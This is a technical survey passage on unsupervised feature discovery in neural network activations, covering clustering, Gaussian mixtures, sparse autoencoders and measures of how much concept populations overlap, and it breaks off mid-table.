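# Evaluating feature-discovery methods on neural activations when concepts overlap

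## Concepts, activations and the methods that look for them

Feature discovery is the search for the properties of inputs that a trained neural network represents. Researchers examine the numbers that the network computes between input and output, without starting from a list of properties. They use the results to interpret models and sometimes to change how the models behave.

An *activation* is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input position, such as a token (a word or word fragment) in a sentence or a patch of an image. The base version of the language model BERT computes 768 numbers per token at each layer, so a corpus of a million tokens gives a million points in a 768-dimensional space for each layer. A *concept* is a property of the input that the network may represent, such as "is French", "is a past-tense verb" or "is a dog". The *population* of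 a concept is the probability distribution of activations from inputs with that property. To sample from the French population, one picks a French token at random, runs the network and records the token's activation.

In the loosest sense, a network represents a concept if some function of the activation reveals whether the concept applies. Most of the literature uses a narrower definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) treats features of the input as directions in activation space, so that each concept contributes its own vector and the activation is the sum of these contributions. These directions rarely coincide with single coordinates, since one coordinate typically mixes many human-interpretable features, as Squires and Ravikumar point out in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026). Neither definition implies that the network uses the concept to produce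 its output. Only an intervention on the activations could show that.

One could train a classifier for each concept from labelled examples, but this would find only the concepts somebody thought to label. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) warn in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* that predefined taxonomies may be incomplete or fit badly with what the network has learned. Unsupervised methods have found candidate concepts that few people would have thought to label. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) mention units that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, to sycophantic phrases and, in vision models, to barbers and the shadows of dogs.

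### Three families of method

Rocchi and colleagues describe most unsupervised methods with one equation, $A \approx ZD$. Each row of $A$ is an activation, each row of $D$ is a candidate concept vector, and $Z$ holds the amount of each concept in each activation. The methods return different results because they place different constraints on $Z$ and $D$.

A partition method puts each activation in exactly one cell, so every row of $Z$ has a single 1 and is otherwise zero. K-means starts from a set of centroids, assigns each point to the nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the mean of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. In *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2023) ran k-means on the activations of BERT and similar models with 600 clusters per layer. They treated each cluster as a concept, meaning a group of words that share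 some linguistic relationship. Earlier work had used hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the closest groups, but the memory this needs grows with the square of the number of points.

**Mixtures.** A mixture method models the density of activations as a weighted sum of Gaussian components,

$$p(x) = \sum_k \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k),$$

where component $k$ has weight $\pi_k$, mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $C_k$. Membership is soft. The *responsibility* of component $k$ for an activation is the probability, by Bayes' theorem, that this component generated it:

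$$R_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_j, C_j)}.$$

The responsibilities of one activation add up to one across the components. A component need not coincide with a concept. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fitted a low-rank Gaussian mixture to activations from two language models and found that complex concepts such as emotions typically span several neighbouring Gaussians.

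**Dictionaries.** A dictionary method returns a set of directions and writes each activation as a combination of them. Principal component analysis (PCA) returns orthogonal directions, ordered by how much variance they account for, and can return at most as many as the space has dimensions. Non-negative matrix factorisation requires every entry of $Z$ and $D$ to be zero or positive, so each activation is a sum of parts that cannot cancel one another. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) learns many more directions than the space has dimensions but uses only a few of them for each activation.

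### Three kinds of overlap

The word "overlap" covers three different situations, and a small example separates them. Suppose that, in two dimensions of some language model, French text adds the vector $f = (1, 0)$ to an activation and legal text adds $\ell = (0.6, 0.8)$. Both vectors have length one. Apart from random scatter, tokens of four kinds of text then land at these points:

| Text | Concepts that apply | Activation |
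|---|---|---|
| English novel | neither | (0, 0) |
| French novel | French | (1, 0) |
| English contract | legal | (0.6, 0.8) |
| French contract | both | (1.6, 0.8) |

*Co-occurrence* is overlap of labels, as when both concepts apply to the French contract. *Direction overlap* is overlap of the vectors that represent the concepts. Here $f$ and $\ell$ have a cosine similarity of 0.6, which puts them about 53 degrees apart, whereas orthogonal directions have a similarity of zero. *Population overlap* means that activations with a concept and activations without it fall in the same part of the space. Scatter alone can produce population overlap, since a numeral in a French novel may yield nearly the same activation as that numeral in an English one. Direction overlap can add to it. The English contract contains no French, but its activation has a component of 0.6 along the French direction,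 so it is closer to the French population on that axis than the English novel is.

None of the three implies the others. For example, two concepts may constantly occur together even if their directions are orthogonal, and French and German may have similar directions even though few tokens belong to both languages.

Suppose k-means divides these texts into two cells, with centroids at the French novel and the English contract. The French contract differs from each centroid by a single unit vector, so it lies at distance exactly one from both, and its cell depends on the scatter. If one concept contributes more strongly than the other, the French contract falls into the stronger concept's cell. In both cases, the output does not record that both concepts apply. A third cell could hold the French contracts, but "French" would then be split across two cells with nothing to link them. Ten concepts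 that combine freely produce 1,024 combinations, each of which would need its own cell.

Soft membership does not solve this problem. Two equally weighted round Gaussians at the same centroids give the French contract and the English novel the same responsibilities, one half for each component, even though neither concept applies to the novel. Responsibilities express uncertainty about which single component produced a point because, in Squires and Ravikumar's formal treatment, the hidden concept in a Gaussian mixture is one label from a finite list, whereas in a dictionary model it is a vector that can have several non-zero entries.

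A dictionary that contains $f$ and $\ell$ can mark both concepts, representing the French contract as $1 \cdot f + 1 \cdot \ell$ and the English novel as $0 \cdot f + 0 \cdot \ell$. A trained dictionary may still fail to do so. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes how pressure towards few active directions favours a single "red triangle" direction over separate ones for "red" and "triangle". Similarly, a single "French contract" direction would need one active unit instead of two.

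### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A network that represents more features than it has dimensions must store some of them along overlapping directions, meaning directions that are not at right angles. This is called *superposition*. For example, if five unit vectors are spread evenly round a plane, neighbouring vectors are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of about 0.31. Neurons that respond to several features are not proof of superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes from a rotation of orthogonal features. Rotating two orthogonal feature directions by 45 degrees makes every neuron respond to both features, but the directions stay orthogonal, and rotating back restores the original code without loss.

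Superposition causes cross-talk, in which one feature registers faintly on the direction of another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that a network can tolerate this interference if features are rare enough, and that frequent or important features tend to get cleaner directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated the effect in small ReLU networks, but cautioned that it is very unclear what carries over to real ones. The main motivation for SAEs is the hypothesis that the effect does carry over.

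An SAE has one hidden layer. For an activation $x$ with $d$ dimensions and a dictionary of $m$ directions, with $m$ much larger than $d$, the encoder and decoder are

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $z$ is a *latent*: a unit with a strength of firing $z_i$ and a direction, which is column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The average number of latents that fire on one activation is the *L0*. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction, usually with a penalty $S$ on codes that are not sparse:

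$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z).$$

The common variants change the non-linearity $\sigma$, the penalty, or the reconstruction term.

The original design uses a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone, and penalises the sum of the latents' values (the L1 norm). Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, explain what goes wrong, and the numbers above serve to illustrate it. Let the encoder read "legal" by projecting onto $\ell$. The English contract scores 1, but the French novel scores 0.6 through cross-talk, and a ReLU lets that through as a false positive. A bias of −0.6 removes the false positive and also cuts the reading for the English contract to 0.4. The L1 penalty makes the underestimate worse, since it charges for the size of a latent's value as well as for its being active. (With only two directions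 an encoder could learn weights that cancel the cross-talk. With more directions than dimensions no linear map cancels all of it.)

**JumpReLU** gives each latent a threshold $\theta_i > 0$, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. A threshold of 0.8 sets the French novel to zero and leaves the English contract at 1. The French contract stays at 1.6, because a threshold doesn't remove cross-talk from a latent that should fire. The penalty counts active latents directly. This count has no useful gradient with respect to the threshold, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate one from the activations in a narrow window around the threshold.

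**TopK** keeps the $k$ largest latents and zeroes the rest. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced the idea for image data, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied it to GPT-4 with 16 million latents. TopK needs no sparsity penalty, and the user sets the L0 directly. With JumpReLU, the L0 depends on training. In the experiments of *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), added noise pushed JumpReLU's L0 as low as 122 against a target of 256, while TopK's stayed fixed by construction. TopK's drawback is that it keeps the same number of latents for every activation, however many concepts apply to it. BatchTopK, a variant, fixes only the average number over a batch.

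**Matryoshka** SAEs change the reconstruction term. Bussmann and colleagues choose a series of dictionary sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$ and add up the reconstruction errors from using only the first $m_1$ latents, only the first $m_2$, and so on. The early latents must therefore reconstruct the activation without the later ones, which favours general concepts. The method is meant to reduce *absorption*, in which a general latent stops firing on some inputs because a more specific latent fires on them instead. In a small model trained on children's stories, a dictionary of 300 latents had one that fired on female words. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" because another latent was specific to that name. Matryoshka training reduces absorption but slightly worsens reconstruction. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*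 (2025), it does not guarantee that different training runs produce the same features.

These choices also amount to assumptions about the data. Hindupur and colleagues show that a ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it suits concepts that such a boundary can separate. TopK suits concepts that differ in angle and all have the same *intrinsic dimension*, the number of directions in which a concept's population varies.

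### The idealised population

Many scores for discovery methods rest on a simpler picture of the data than any of this. In that picture every activation carries exactly one label $c$, and the activations with label $k$ follow

$$x \mid c = k \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}(\mu_k, \sigma^2 I), \qquad \lVert \mu_j - \mu_k \rVert \gg \sigma \ \text{ for } j \neq k.$$

The formula assumes one label per point, a Gaussian shape, the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction and for every concept, and clear gaps between the populations. The k-means objective, which sums squared distances to the nearest centroid, closely matches these assumptions. Fitting a mixture of equally weighted round Gaussians reduces to minimizing this objective as their common variance shrinks to zero.

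This picture is attractive because the question has an answer within it. Squires and Ravikumar prove that a finite mixture of distinct Gaussians is identifiable. This means that, with unlimited data, the distribution of activations determines the components, though not their names. The result holds even if the components differ in spread or have no clear gaps between them, but it requires each point to have only one label, a condition the French contract violates.

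In an ideal case, the data determine a dictionary's concept vectors up to order and scale. The theorem assumes that each activation is an exact sum of at most $s$ concept vectors, that any $2s$ of the vectors are linearly independent, and that every combination of $s$ concepts has some chance of occurring. To allow two concepts at once, any four vectors must be independent, which requires at least four dimensions. Concepts in a hierarchy violate the last assumption because, for example, "comma" cannot occur without "punctuation mark". Standard SAE training does not enforce the independence condition, and Squires and Ravikumar cite findings that one SAE design, trained on the same data from different random seeds, can return very different concepts.

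### No list of true concepts

No one has a full list of the concepts that a real network represents, so every test of a method's output has to use a substitute for the true list.

The training objective is the easiest substitute for ground truth, but a dictionary can reconstruct activations from few latents without finding their parts. Gao and colleagues give the example of an infinitely wide autoencoder with $k = 1$, which could cover the space densely with latents and reconstruct every activation perfectly without having any structure. Hawasly and colleagues, who state that there is no inherent ground-truth clustering to rely on, compare clusters with human annotations such as parts of speech. They first fine-tune the model on the annotation task so that it is more likely to represent those categories. In one of their tests, Bussmann and colleagues build artificial data in 20 dimensions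 from a tree of known features. The correct answer is then certain, but how realistic the data are depends on how they were built.

Rocchi and colleagues use the directions that a supervised model learns from labelled concepts as their reference. They call these directions a partial check because the labels reflect human choices and biases. Gao and colleagues searched for the best single latent for each of 61 labelled classification tasks, and acknowledge that this measure relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. A poor result on such a task could mean that the method missed the concept or that the network does not represent it in that form.

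## How concept populations in real activations differ from Gaussian clusters

The idealised concept population has a Gaussian shape, spreads equally in every direction, is well separated from other concepts and forms one compact region. Measurements on transformer models mostly contradict the assumptions about spread, separation and compactness. The Gaussian assumption holds fairly well along single neurons but fails along the directions that matter most for finding concepts.

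### Unequal spread

Activations are *anisotropic* if they vary much more in some directions than in others. Researchers also use the word in a different sense, for activations that all point in roughly the same direction from the origin, forming a narrow cone. For example, *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) reported an average cosine similarity of about 0.99 between randomly chosen words in the last layer of GPT-2.

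A high average cosine doesn't show that the spread is unequal. Take two independent activations from a cloud with mean $\mu$ and covariance $C$. Their expected dot product is $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, and each has expected squared length $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr} C$, so if lengths do not vary much,

$$\text{average cosine} \approx \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr} C}.$$

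A perfectly round cloud far from the origin has an average cosine near one between its points. Subtracting the mean brings that average down to about zero. K-means returns the same clusters before and after this subtraction, because it uses only differences between points. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that just one to three coordinates often dominate cosine measures, which is another weakness of these measures.

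*IsoScore*, which Rudman, Gillman and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses the covariance alone. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$ be the variances along the principal components. The published definition simplifies to

$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}, \qquad \text{IsoScore} = \frac{D - 1}{d - 1}.$$

Here $D$ is an effective number of dimensions. It equals $d$ if all the variances are equal and 1 if only one is nonzero, so IsoScore runs from 0 to 1. A simpler measure is the leading component's share of the total variance, $\lambda_1 / \sum_i \lambda_i$.

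Both measures are usually computed on the whole cloud of activations, whereas the idealisation describes each concept's population separately. Distance between clusters is enough to make the pooled cloud anisotropic, even if every cluster is round. Suppose two equally common populations are perfectly round, with variance 1 in each of 768 dimensions, and their means lie 10 units apart. The pooled variance is $1 + 5^2 = 26$ along the line between the means and 1 in every other direction. IsoScore falls to 0.57 although each population is ideal. The leading component captures only 3.3% of the variance, which can suggest that the pooled cloud is nearly round.

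This point has changed how researchers see anisotropy, which early work treated as a defect of training. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reviews later findings that some conclusions depended on fragile metrics, that fully isotropic spaces can be incompatible with clustered representations, and that training can benefit from more anisotropy. Researchers still haven't agreed on the cause, but candidates include the training objective, the gradients of rare tokens, and self-attention.

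Bernas and colleagues also measured how far each token's input embedding moves between training checkpoints after warm-up. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, frequent tokens stayed closer to their average position, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log-frequency and mean distance. In EuroBERT, the correlation was about −0.2 for the 210-million-parameter model and 0.1 for the 610-million one. The team suggests that masked-word training and balanced sampling across languages may explain the weaker result. These findings are only suggestive about whether concepts have equal spread, because they concern movement during training. In a finished model, every occurrence of a token starts from the same embedding, and the spread of its activations comes from context. Bernas and colleagues also fitted low-rank subspaces to activations. The training gradients had unusually high energy in these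 subspaces, and more of their anisotropy lay there than in control subspaces of equal rank. This may mean that training keeps strengthening a few directions at the expense of the rest.

### Gaussian neurons

The best evidence for Gaussian shape comes from Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. For each coordinate of the activation vector, which they call a neuron, they collected the values over all inputs with one class label, such as "Sports" in a set of news articles. They then measured *skewness*, which is 0 for a symmetric distribution, and *kurtosis*, which is 3 for a Gaussian and higher if the tails are heavier. They also measured the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the observed cumulative distribution and that of a Gaussian with the same mean and variance. They called a neuron "practically normal" if this gap was at most 0.1.

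For GPT-2 on the AG-News data, the averages at five of the twelve layers were:

| Layer | Kurtosis | Skewness | Share practically normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.93 | 0.043 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 3.41 | −0.014 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 3.61 | 0.005 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 3.28 | 0.004 | 0.99 |
| 12 | 3.21 | −0.001 | 0.99 |

Kurtosis falls toward 3 with depth, though not quite steadily. Across five datasets, it ranged from 3.02 to 3.94 in GPT-2 and from 3.16 to 3.99 in Llama-3.2-3B.

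The experimental setup favours tidy populations. Haider and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 for three epochs on the same class labels and recorded only the last token, where the model predicts the label. For Llama, they used few-shot prompts without fine-tuning but kept only inputs the model classified correctly. The skewness figures are also hard to interpret because averaging across neurons cancels positive skew against negative.

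The 0.1 threshold is lenient. An equal mixture of two Gaussians three standard deviations apart has two visible peaks, but its statistic is only about 0.06. A Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and a kurtosis of 6, has about the same statistic. The test would therefore detect islands of activations that are far apart but miss islands a few standard deviations apart, which weakens Haider and colleagues' argument that it would have revealed disconnected islands.

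Even if every neuron looked perfectly Gaussian, the joint distribution might not be Gaussian. A distribution in many dimensions is Gaussian only if its projection on *every* direction is Gaussian, and the neurons are only 768 of the possible directions in GPT-2. If each activation is a sum of feature vectors, neurons should also look more Gaussian than other directions, because each neuron adds up small contributions from many features, and sums of many independent contributions tend towards a Gaussian.

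A made-up population of 2,000 independent features illustrates the size of this effect. Each feature is active with strength 1 on 1% of activations, and its direction is a unit vector in 768 dimensions whose entries have equal size and random signs. One such on–off feature has a kurtosis of about 98. Each neuron combines all 2,000 features with weights of equal size, which divides the excess over 3 by 2,000, so the neuron's kurtosis is about 3.05. The random signs also bring its skewness close to zero.

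When the same activations are projected onto the vector of one feature, the 99% on which that feature is off form a narrow spike around zero. This spike contains only cross-talk from the other features and has a standard deviation of about 0.16. The remaining 1% form a separate bump around 1, some six standard deviations away. The kurtosis along this direction is about 10, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is still only about 0.05, because a bump with 1% of the points barely changes the cumulative distribution. A rare concept could therefore be perfectly separable and still go undetected by a test for practical normality.

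The same thing happens within a single concept's population. Among French texts, for example, projections onto the "legal" direction form a spike for novels and a bump for contracts. The French population therefore consists of two clumps, even if each neuron's activations look Gaussian.

### Overlap and the informative tail

Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, measured populations along concept directions instead of neurons. Their main model was Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, with the image model CLIP ViT-L/14 and the text model Qwen3-Embedding-4B for comparison. The concepts came from human labels: objects and materials in image regions, topics in software reviews, parts of an argument in student essays, and emotions in Reddit comments. For each concept $c$ they obtained a vector $v_c$, for example by training a linear classifier on labelled activations.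 The score of an activation $z$ is its dot product with that vector,

$$s_c(z) = \langle z, v_c \rangle.$$

Scores of tokens or image patches labelled with the concept were compared with scores from inputs that didn't contain the concept at all. This comparison excludes the unlabelled parts of inputs that do contain the concept, which matters because attention can carry information about a concept to neighbouring tokens.

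Activations without the concept had roughly normal scores centred on zero at every layer. In early layers, the scores of activations with the concept overlapped heavily with these. The share of activations with the concept that scored above the 98th percentile of those without it grew with depth, then levelled off in the middle layers. In the OpenSurfaces image set, even at the best layer, an average of only about 40% of the patches that people had labelled with a material scored above the 98th percentile of patches from images without that material. The share was generally lower for text datasets than for image datasets.

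The shape of the population matters as much as the overlap. Goldberg and colleagues found that much of the population did not shift, while a small part stretched into a heavy upper tail of activations they call *SuperActivators*. Two Gaussians of equal width with means 1.8 standard deviations apart would also put 40% of one above the 98th percentile of the other, but the whole population would have shifted. Most images that contained a material had at least one patch above the 98th percentile.

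That threshold would be too low for detecting a concept in a whole image, because an image cut into 256 patches would have about five patches above it on average even if the concept were absent. Goldberg and colleagues declared a concept present if the highest score in the input passed a threshold, which they chose separately for each concept on validation data. The table compares this rule with the best of five alternatives, using linear classifiers on the Llama model. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

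| Dataset | Highest score | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| COCO (objects) | 0.83 | 0.69, asking the model directly |
| OpenSurfaces (materials) | 0.57 | 0.51, mean over tokens |
| Pascal (objects and parts) | 0.82 | 0.71, mean over tokens |
| PERSUADE (essays) | 0.64 | 0.55, one vector for the whole input |
| El Capitan (reviews) | 0.70 | 0.58, one vector for the whole input |
| GoEmotions (comments) | 0.45 | 0.35, one vector for the whole input |

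Taking the highest score could work well even if most of the population were cleanly separated. To rule out such separation, Goldberg and colleagues varied the threshold so that a chosen fraction of the activations with the concept passed it. For most concepts, F1 was highest when only 5–10% passed, because lower thresholds also admitted too many activations without the concept.

On the main datasets, the highest-score rule came first in 47 of 48 combinations of dataset, model and kind of concept vector. On the team's augmented version of iSarcasm, a set of sarcastic tweets, it came first in only one of eight combinations. For concept vectors from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the rule stayed competitive but the fraction hardly mattered. Goldberg and colleagues think this is because SAE training already favours sparse firing.

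They also offer an explanation for the tail. Suppose an attention head both selects tokens by their score along $v_c$ and writes its output along $v_c$. Ignoring everything else in the layer, the score of token $i$ changes by

$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, s_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j(\gamma\, s_i s_j),$$

where $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are the strengths of the selecting and the writing. A token with a high score attends more to other high-scoring tokens, so it receives a larger addition. Take five tokens with scores 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, and set $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.3$. One step turns the scores 0, 1 and 2 into about 0.30, 1.40 and 2.52. The gap between the lower pair has grown by 10% and the gap between the upper pair by 12%. Goldberg and colleagues prove that upper gaps grow faster whenever the attention-weighted scores are positively skewed. With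 $\gamma = 1$ the result reverses, since both high-scoring tokens now attend mainly to the top one and receive similar additions: the lower gap grows by 37% and the upper by 23%. The theory therefore predicts a tail that first stretches and eventually evens out.

Goldberg and colleagues found at least one head of this kind for every concept in every model they tested, with a median of six. In 80 of 83 concept-model pairs, removing these heads shrank the gap between the tail and the middle of the distribution more than removing random heads did. But the theory assumes a distribution that is already skewed and does not explain where the first asymmetry comes from.

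Some of the overlap may come from the labels or the scoring rather than the model. A person who outlines a car labels every patch inside the outline, including blank stretches of door that may hold no evidence of a car. The "car" population may therefore include activations that don't encode "car" at all. A single score can also miss a difference that several directions together would reveal. This second problem is less serious for linear classifiers, because training picks their direction to separate the two groups.

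Some of the overlap may also be temporary. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that successive layers add to the activation. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, each layer partly reversed the contribution of the layer before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. They interpret this as one layer writing candidate features and the next removing those that do not fit. In an example from Goldberg and colleagues, the score for "person" was fairly high on a dog's reflection in a car mirror. A candidate feature that had not yet been removed could produce such a score, although neither team tested the connection. The effect was absent in GPT-2, so it cannot explain the neuron measurements from that model.

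The findings on neurons and concept directions are compatible, because a neuron mixes many features and looks Gaussian, while a direction fitted to one concept picks out the part that attention has stretched. Even along neurons, classes overlap more than the phrase "minimal overlap" in Haider and colleagues' abstract suggests. They compared every pair of classes on a scale where 100% means complete overlap. In Llama, on a dataset of emotions, 42% of the comparisons exceeded 75% overlap and only 4% fell below 25%. Overlap was much lower in fine-tuned BERT on encyclopaedia topics, with 86% of comparisons below 25%.

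### Circles, hierarchies and ranges

Some concepts form circles or other curves instead of a single blob. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, and the months in another. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line of text along an open curve through a few dimensions.

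On a circle of radius 1, the mean of the "day of the week" population is the centre, where no activation lies. Straight-line distance also misstates how far apart the days are. Neighbouring days are 0.90 apart along the circle and 0.87 apart in a straight line, but days three steps apart are 2.69 along the circle and only 1.95 in a straight line. Bernas and colleagues use the general form of this relation. For a short distance $r$ along a curved surface, the straight-line distance $t$ satisfies

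$$t^2 \approx r^2 - \tfrac{1}{12}\,\kappa\, r^4,$$

where $\kappa$ measures the curvature in that direction and equals 1 for this circle. Curvature also changes the shape of projections. Seven equally spaced days have a kurtosis of 1.5 along any axis in the plane of the circle, half the Gaussian value. Heavy tails push kurtosis up and circles pull it down, so an average near 3 could conceal both.

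Concept hierarchies produce populations made of smaller populations. The COCO concepts in Goldberg and colleagues' study include "vehicle" alongside "bus", "car", "train" and "truck". Every bus patch is also a vehicle patch, so the vehicle population contains one clump for each kind of vehicle. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied the vectors that Gemma and Llama 3 use for output words. They found that, after a suitable linear transformation, the vector for a category was roughly at right angles to the step from that category to a subcategory. If activations follow the same pattern, all vehicles share a position along the "vehicle" direction and form separate clumps in the directions at right angles to it.

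The strength of an activation along a direction can change which concept applies. Haider and colleagues describe how one Llama neuron responds to science and technology news. Articles near the neuron's average value for that class were about microprocessors. Those near the top of its range for the class mixed technology with business, such as subscription plans for wireless access, and those near the bottom had elements of sport or world news. These examples are illustrative, since they come from ten texts at each point and a language model named the themes.

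Haider and colleagues provide firmer evidence from an intervention on GPT-2. They set selected neurons to zero only when their values fell within 2.5 standard deviations of a class's mean. On AG-News, this reduced accuracy on the target class by 0.85, about as much as silencing the neurons entirely. Accuracy on the other classes fell by 0.06, compared with 0.16 under full silencing, so the same neurons evidently carried information about other classes at other values. Restricting the intervention to a range also spared other concepts in SAE latents from Gemma-2-2B, which suggests that a latent can have several meanings at different activation strengths.

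Concepts like these differ in intrinsic dimension. A concept that is either absent or present with varying strength needs one dimension, while the days of the week need two. The number of dimensions may also vary between regions of the space. Bernas and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which the neighbourhoods of token embeddings often failed statistical tests for a single smooth surface, and assume smoothness only within small regions of similar meaning.

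### What goes wrong for methods that assume the ideal

K-means can miss a concept when activations vary widely in an unrelated direction, because it chooses clusters to minimize squared distance to their centers. Suppose two equally common populations barely overlap, with means a distance $\Delta$ apart, and both have standard deviation $s$ along an unrelated direction. Separating the populations reduces the mean squared distance by about $\Delta^2/4$. Cutting both in half along the unrelated direction reduces it by $2s^2/\pi$, which is larger when $s$ exceeds about $0.63\,\Delta$. If the means are four standard deviations apart, measured along the line between them, a spread of about 2.5 of those standard deviations in an irrelevant direction, perhaps sentence length, is enough for k-means with two clusters to miss the concept. A Gaussian mixture can avoid this if each component has its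 own full covariance, but in 768 dimensions each full covariance has about 295,000 free parameters.

Heavy tails cause a different problem for mixtures. A single Gaussian cannot fit both the bulk of a population and its tail, so a mixture tends to fit them with separate components. The component for the bulk may also include activations without the concept. We should therefore expect several components for one concept, as Shafran and colleagues found for emotions.

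Overlap most harms methods that summarise a population by its mean. Suppose 10% of the activations with a concept lie five standard deviations above the background and the other 90% are indistinguishable from it. The mean is then only half a standard deviation above the background, so the centroid barely reflects a signal that is almost unmistakable in the tail. A partition method must also assign the indistinguishable 90% to a cluster, usually with the background. The cluster directions can still be useful. Goldberg and colleagues clustered CLIP activations into 1,000 groups and matched the centroids to COCO concepts. With the same method of finding concepts, averaging the scores over an image gave an F1 of 0.54, while taking the highest score gave 0.70.

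A circle has no natural division into clusters. If the days of the week lie on a circle, k-means with seven clusters can return the seven days, but its output doesn't show their order or what they share. With three clusters, it divides the days arbitrarily. PCA recovers the plane of the circle, but the variance is equal in every direction within that plane, so the two axes it returns have no individual meaning. An SAE needs at least three latents to cover the circle, because latents cannot be negative and two directions with positive weights reach only part of a plane. A matching test that expects one latent per concept would then count two of the three as surplus. Hierarchies lead to similar splits, with latents for "bus" and "car" but possibly none for "vehicle".

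A JumpReLU latent has a single threshold, so it cannot fire on a concept in the middle of a range of strengths without also firing on whatever lies above it. TopK uses a fixed number of latents, which works poorly when concepts differ in dimension. An activation with three one-dimensional concepts needs three latents, whereas one with three circular concepts may need six, two for each circle.

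## Measuring how much two concept populations overlap

Several standard measures estimate how easily activations with a concept can be told apart from those without it, given a sample labeled for that concept. They differ mainly in what they assume about the shape of the two populations. In the formulas below, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the means of the activations with and without the concept, $\Delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$, and $\Sigma$ is a covariance that both populations share.

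### Choosing a direction

The *separation index* $d'$ ("d-prime") comes from signal detection theory. It is the distance between the two means along a direction $w$, in units of the standard deviation along that direction:

$$d'(w) = \frac{|w^\top \Delta|}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}}.$$

The *Fisher ratio* is the square of $d'$. (Some textbooks add the two populations' covariances instead of averaging them, which halves the ratio.) Both measures are largest along the *Fisher direction*, $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$, and the value of $d'$ there is the *Mahalanobis distance*:

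$$D = \sqrt{\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta}.$$

Interpretability researchers often use the difference-of-means direction, $w = \Delta$, instead of the Fisher direction. The two coincide if the populations have the same spread in every direction, but can differ greatly if the spread is unequal. For example, suppose that a concept shifts the mean by 2 along each of two axes, and that activations within each population have a standard deviation of 1 along the first axis and 5 along the second. Along the difference of means, the populations are 2.83 apart with a standard deviation of 3.61, so $d'$ is 0.78. The Fisher direction is within three degrees of the first axis and gives a $d'$ of 2.04.

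*Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (2020) explains the gap geometrically. The Mahalanobis distance is the distance between the means divided by the spread of the activations that lie on the line through the means, which is 1.39 in the example. Projecting every activation onto that line gives a larger spread, 3.61, because it also includes variation from activations off the line. A histogram of activations projected onto the difference of means can therefore show far more overlap than there is in the full space.

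Computing the Fisher direction requires inverting the covariance matrix. With 500 labelled activations in 768 dimensions, the sample covariance has no inverse, and some flat boundary will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore have to regularise the covariance and measure $d'$ on held-out activations. The difference of means needs no inverse and is much more stable in small samples.

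### Measures of ranking, overlap and error

The *AUROC* can be computed from any score, such as the projection of an activation onto $w$, and depends only on the order of the scores. It is the probability that a random activation with the concept scores above a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

The *Bhattacharyya coefficient* compares two densities $p_1$ and $p_0$ across the whole space:

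$$BC = \int \sqrt{p_1(x)\, p_0(x)}\; dx.$$

It is 1 if the densities are identical and 0 if they never overlap. The *lowest possible error*, or Bayes error, is the error rate of a classifier that always assigns the more probable label to each activation. No classifier that uses only the activation can do better. The overlap also limits how closely any clustering can match the labels.

| Measure | What it needs | Role of Gaussian shape |
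|---|---|---|
| $d'$, Fisher ratio | A direction, means and variances | Needed to convert the value into an error rate |
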